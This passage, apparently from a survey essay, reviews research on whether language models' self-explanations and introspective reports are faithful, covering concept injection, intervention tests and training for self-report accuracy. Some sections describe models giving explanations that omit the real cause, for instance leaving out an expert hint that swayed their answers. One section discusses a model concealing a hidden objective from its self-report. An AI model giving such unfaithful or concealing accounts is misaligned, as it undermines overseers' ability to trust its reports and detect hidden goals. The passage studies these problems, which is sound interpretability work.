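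A single failed swap refutes the report of M*, because the circuit has only two internal variables and we know what both do. In a large network, a failed swap may only mean that the experimenter looked in the wrong place or used the wrong kind of map. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats a claim that fails as "not established" rather than false.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, also puts interventions first. It recommends three further checks: comparing the model's self-report with the results of other methods, rewording the question, and measuring whether the model's confidence in its explanations matches their accuracy.

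### Explanations that leave out the real cause

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum at about 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

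The school method gives the same sum, so it passes the behaviour test, but it fails the reading test because the traced paths have no step that carries a 1. The researchers also had causal evidence for the final-digit path from another task, completing the year in a citation. Replacing the model's "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature changed the year from 1995 to 1998. Tracing misses some of what a network computes, so a carried 1 could exist somewhere, but the model's account still omits the route that the researchers found. The account and the route probably differ because the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but learned to add by a different process. One wrong explanation doesn't show that the model misdescribes all its arithmetic.

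Some explanations fail even the behaviour test. Eftekharizadeh took 2,116 multiple-choice questions and added to each a claim that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three small models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, from a baseline of about 22%. But when the four models in the study explained their answers, they rarely gave the expert's opinion as a reason. Three did so in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%. An explanation that omits the expert implies that deleting the claim would not change the answer, which is wrong for many of these answers.

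A model could still use the hint when it writes the explanation, without mentioning it. The evidence on whether this happens is inconclusive. In the most promising of the three main cases, a direction in the model's internal states encoded the hint very accurately, and editing that direction had a larger effect than editing a comparable random one. But editing a direction fitted to scrambled labels had 61–76% of the effect of editing the hint direction. Another model passed on one measure, but the real and control edits differed in size, and changing the hint also changed whether the hint agreed with the answer.

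*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also relies on the behaviour test, treating the observable effect of changing an input as a stand-in for the internal computation. In its example, a model judges whether Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, was being generous. If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's judgement, a good explanation should mention that word. An explanation that passes such a test names something that influenced the answer, but it may still be wrong about how that influence worked.

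### Can a model notice a change inside itself?

Lindsey tested grounding by injecting concepts into Anthropic's Claude models. To obtain a vector for a concept, Lindsey recorded a model's internal state after asking it to talk about a word, then subtracted the average state for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, and added the vector while the model answered. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

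A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the injected word, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own output. The vectors also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. The experiment therefore supports the narrow claim that some of these reports depend on the internal state they describe. It does not test whether that state affects the rest of the model's behaviour as a self-model would predict. Lindsey also warns that the model usually fails, and that it may invent further details, such as how the thought feels.

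Another of these experiments shows that a grounded report can be false. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's state from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its report depended on an internal trace of what it had been about to say, which is normally good evidence of an intention, but the report was false because Lindsey had written the word.

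Other researchers have repeated the injection experiment with open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) covers 821 concepts in a Qwen model and a Llama model. Neither model reported an injection in runs without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama), but when a concept was injected, they often detected the injection and then named the wrong concept. Such a report tracks something like a change in the model's state, rather than the particular concept injected.

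A model's answers may understate what its internal states register. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that information about an injection appears in the middle layers and weakens before the output. Training can also greatly improve detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that light fine-tuning in another study raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with 71.2% of unfamiliar concepts named correctly and no false positives.

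Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models detect injections specifically, rather than just that something is odd. If every trial is either normal or injected, a model that detects only oddness can answer as accurately as one that detects injections. The researchers therefore added trials in which the only oddity was a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced the original pattern, often classified these trials as injections. Even when the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference.

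This is a good objection to how the self-model's variable is labeled. A model that reports "injected" whenever its state is unusual will be wrong about which interventions would change its report. The reports may still have an internal cause, though, and Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models lack introspection. They also couldn't test the Claude models from the original study this way.

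They set a higher standard for introspection, which requires a representation *about* another internal state. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the state's size exceeds some threshold could detect injections reliably without monitoring the state in that sense. In causal abstraction, such a rule is a self-model with one variable, and it can be accurate. The three tests don't settle whether it counts as introspection.

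*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) intervened on internal components to find those that produce the reports. It found some that affect whether a model reports an injection and others that affect which position in the text it reports. The visible text was the same with and without the injection, so the model couldn't have learned about the injection by reading. This is good evidence for an internal causal route from the injected state to the report, although these reports describe an artificial disturbance and not the model's ordinary reasons for acting.

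The reading test has a similar problem. In some studies, researchers sort inputs into groups according to a model's internal states, show the model a few labelled examples, and ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did at least as well as the models. The models could therefore have used the input's meaning without reading their internal states. When the researchers removed the connection with meaning by deriving the labels from a direction fitted to shuffled data, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common label.

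### Training models to describe themselves

*Looking Inward*, an early study of this kind by Felix Binder and colleagues in 2024, tested behaviour. As Singh and colleagues describe it, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a different model with the same information. This suggests that the first model had some access to facts about itself that the other lacked, but it could have succeeded by simulating its own answer, without representing what causes that answer.

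In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) gave a model preferences it could not have read about anywhere. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose between products on behalf of 100 invented characters. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as a washing machine's noise and price. The training data included the choices but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model for the weights and compared its reply with the weights that best explained its choices.

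| Stage of training | Correlation between choices and intended weights | Correlation between choices and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before its reports of how it was choosing became accurate, and nobody trained it to make accurate reports. These correlations are part of the behaviour test. To test whether the reports and choices had a common cause, the researchers trained 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter. They then estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices and, separately, to the reports. The average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical patterns. The researchers also checked these estimates by patching between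 the two tasks.

In the models that reported their preferences accurately, both the choices and the reports relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate models, the reports still relied most on layer 38, but the choices relied most on layer 49. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the mechanism it already has for verbal reports to use it. In a further experiment that supports this, a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences did markedly better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

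These results are evidence that accurate reports share part of their mechanism with the choices they describe. The comparison covers each character's preferences as a whole. A full intervention test would also have to change one weight inside the network, such as the weight on noise, and check that the choices change by the predicted amount while the weight on price keeps its effect.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) comes closer to the intervention test, because its models have to predict the effects of internal changes. For example, a model has to predict how Qwen3-8B would complete "Paris is the capital of" if part of its internal state were replaced with the corresponding part from "Rome is the capital of". Li, Guo and colleagues made many such replacements, trained models on the results, and then tested them on new ones. Qwen3-8B predicted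 the outcome exactly in 64% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, after the same training about Qwen, did so in 54%, and Qwen without the training did so in 5%.

A model can learn a self-model that correctly predicts the effects of many internal interventions, though it is still wrong in more than a third of cases. The model that answers is a retrained copy, and its answers describe the unchanged original, which is the network as it was before retraining. The question also includes the replacement state, so the model doesn't have to find that state within itself.

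Qwen's ten-point advantage over Llama need not come from being the same agent, since a close relative can apparently have much of the same advantage. In a related task, in which models described what internal features represent, Llama-3-8B described the features of Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. Li and colleagues found that models explained a network better the more their internal states resembled that network's.

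### Which limits apply to whom

An agent can't hold a complete copy of its current state and still have room for anything else. With n bits of memory, it has 2ⁿ possible states, and a copy that leaves even one bit free has at most n − 1 bits, too few to distinguish them all. An outside examiner with a larger memory doesn't have this limit. The limit doesn't rule out an accurate self-model, because an abstraction needs far less room than a full copy. A variable for "the first pair matches" takes one bit, however many transistors the comparison uses. The agent's beliefs about itself can be another coarse variable, so the self-model doesn't have to contain a full copy of itself, which would contain another, and so on.

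Examining a state can also change it. Lindsey told models to write a sentence without thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The models represented the word less strongly than when told to think about it, but still more strongly than normal. Asking a model whether it is thinking about aquariums could therefore make it do so. An outside examiner can avoid this by running one copy of the network with the question and another without it.

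A transformer that produces text one word at a time can partly avoid the problem too. Its internal states for earlier words don't change when it reads later ones, so asking it about an answer it has already given doesn't change the computation that produced that answer. But it can't examine its current computation without adding to it.

The intervention test is also hard for an agent to run on itself, because it compares what happens with and without a change from the same starting point. An examiner with copies of a network can run both versions, but an agent that goes through only one has to guess what would have happened in the other. Neuroscientists studying a living brain have the same problem. They can't return it to an earlier state, so they must compare many similar trials instead.

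An agent that has access only to its inputs and outputs can still apply the behaviour test to itself, such as by answering altered versions of a question and comparing the answers. For the reading and intervention tests, it needs somebody else's measurements or tools of its own. Self-knowledge in general does not have this limit, because a language model with its own weights and a computer to run them on could carry out the whole procedure on a copy of itself, just as an outside examiner would. Its introspection might suggest a good hypothesis, but the experiment would provide the evidence. Barez and colleagues recommend treating today's self-reports the same way, as hypotheses for other methods to test.

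The choice of map is a problem for both the examiner and the agent. The report of M* becomes true if "changing the first comparison" may include rewiring D2. If any map is allowed, Sutter and colleagues' theorem supports a similar defence of almost any self-model that gives the right answers. The agent could always say that by "compare" it meant whatever makes its report true.

Fixing the map in advance prevents this if the rules also exclude contrived maps. Geiger and colleagues mention one possible restriction, allowing only interventions that are meaningful operations on a representation. This would presumably exclude rewiring D2, but it requires first deciding which parts of the system are representations.

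An agent's self-report is especially poor evidence that it omits no causes of the agent's behavior. The agent can't report a cause that is missing from its self-model, and if it has a reason to mislead, it may conceal a cause that it does represent. Barez and colleagues therefore hold that a self-report alone can't establish that a model has no hidden objective. An outside examiner can look for unreported causes by changing the parts that the report leaves out, but a large network has too many combinations of parts to test them all.

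Training can make a false self-model true in two ways. Suppose M*'s printout misdescribes how its circuit works. An engineer could change the printout to "I work out the whole answer in one step", which is true of the current circuit. Or the engineer could keep the printout and rewire the circuit to match, so that it combines D1 with a separate comparison of the second pair. Neither change alters any of the sixteen answers, so the behaviour test can't distinguish them.

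The same ambiguity arises with language models. Li and colleagues avoided it by holding the original network fixed while they trained the explanations, but they point out that training could instead make a model's behaviour fit its explanations. Atkinson and colleagues trained only the choices, yet both the mechanism and the accuracy of the reports changed.

An outside examiner can separate these effects by keeping a copy of the network from before the training and testing the old and new reports against both versions. An agent without such a copy can examine only its present mechanism. Either one must repeat the check after further training, because the relevant variables may have moved within the network. If the training rewarded reports for passing tests based on particular interventions, the new check should use different interventions, since the model may have learned to predict those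 cases without learning how its own mechanism works.
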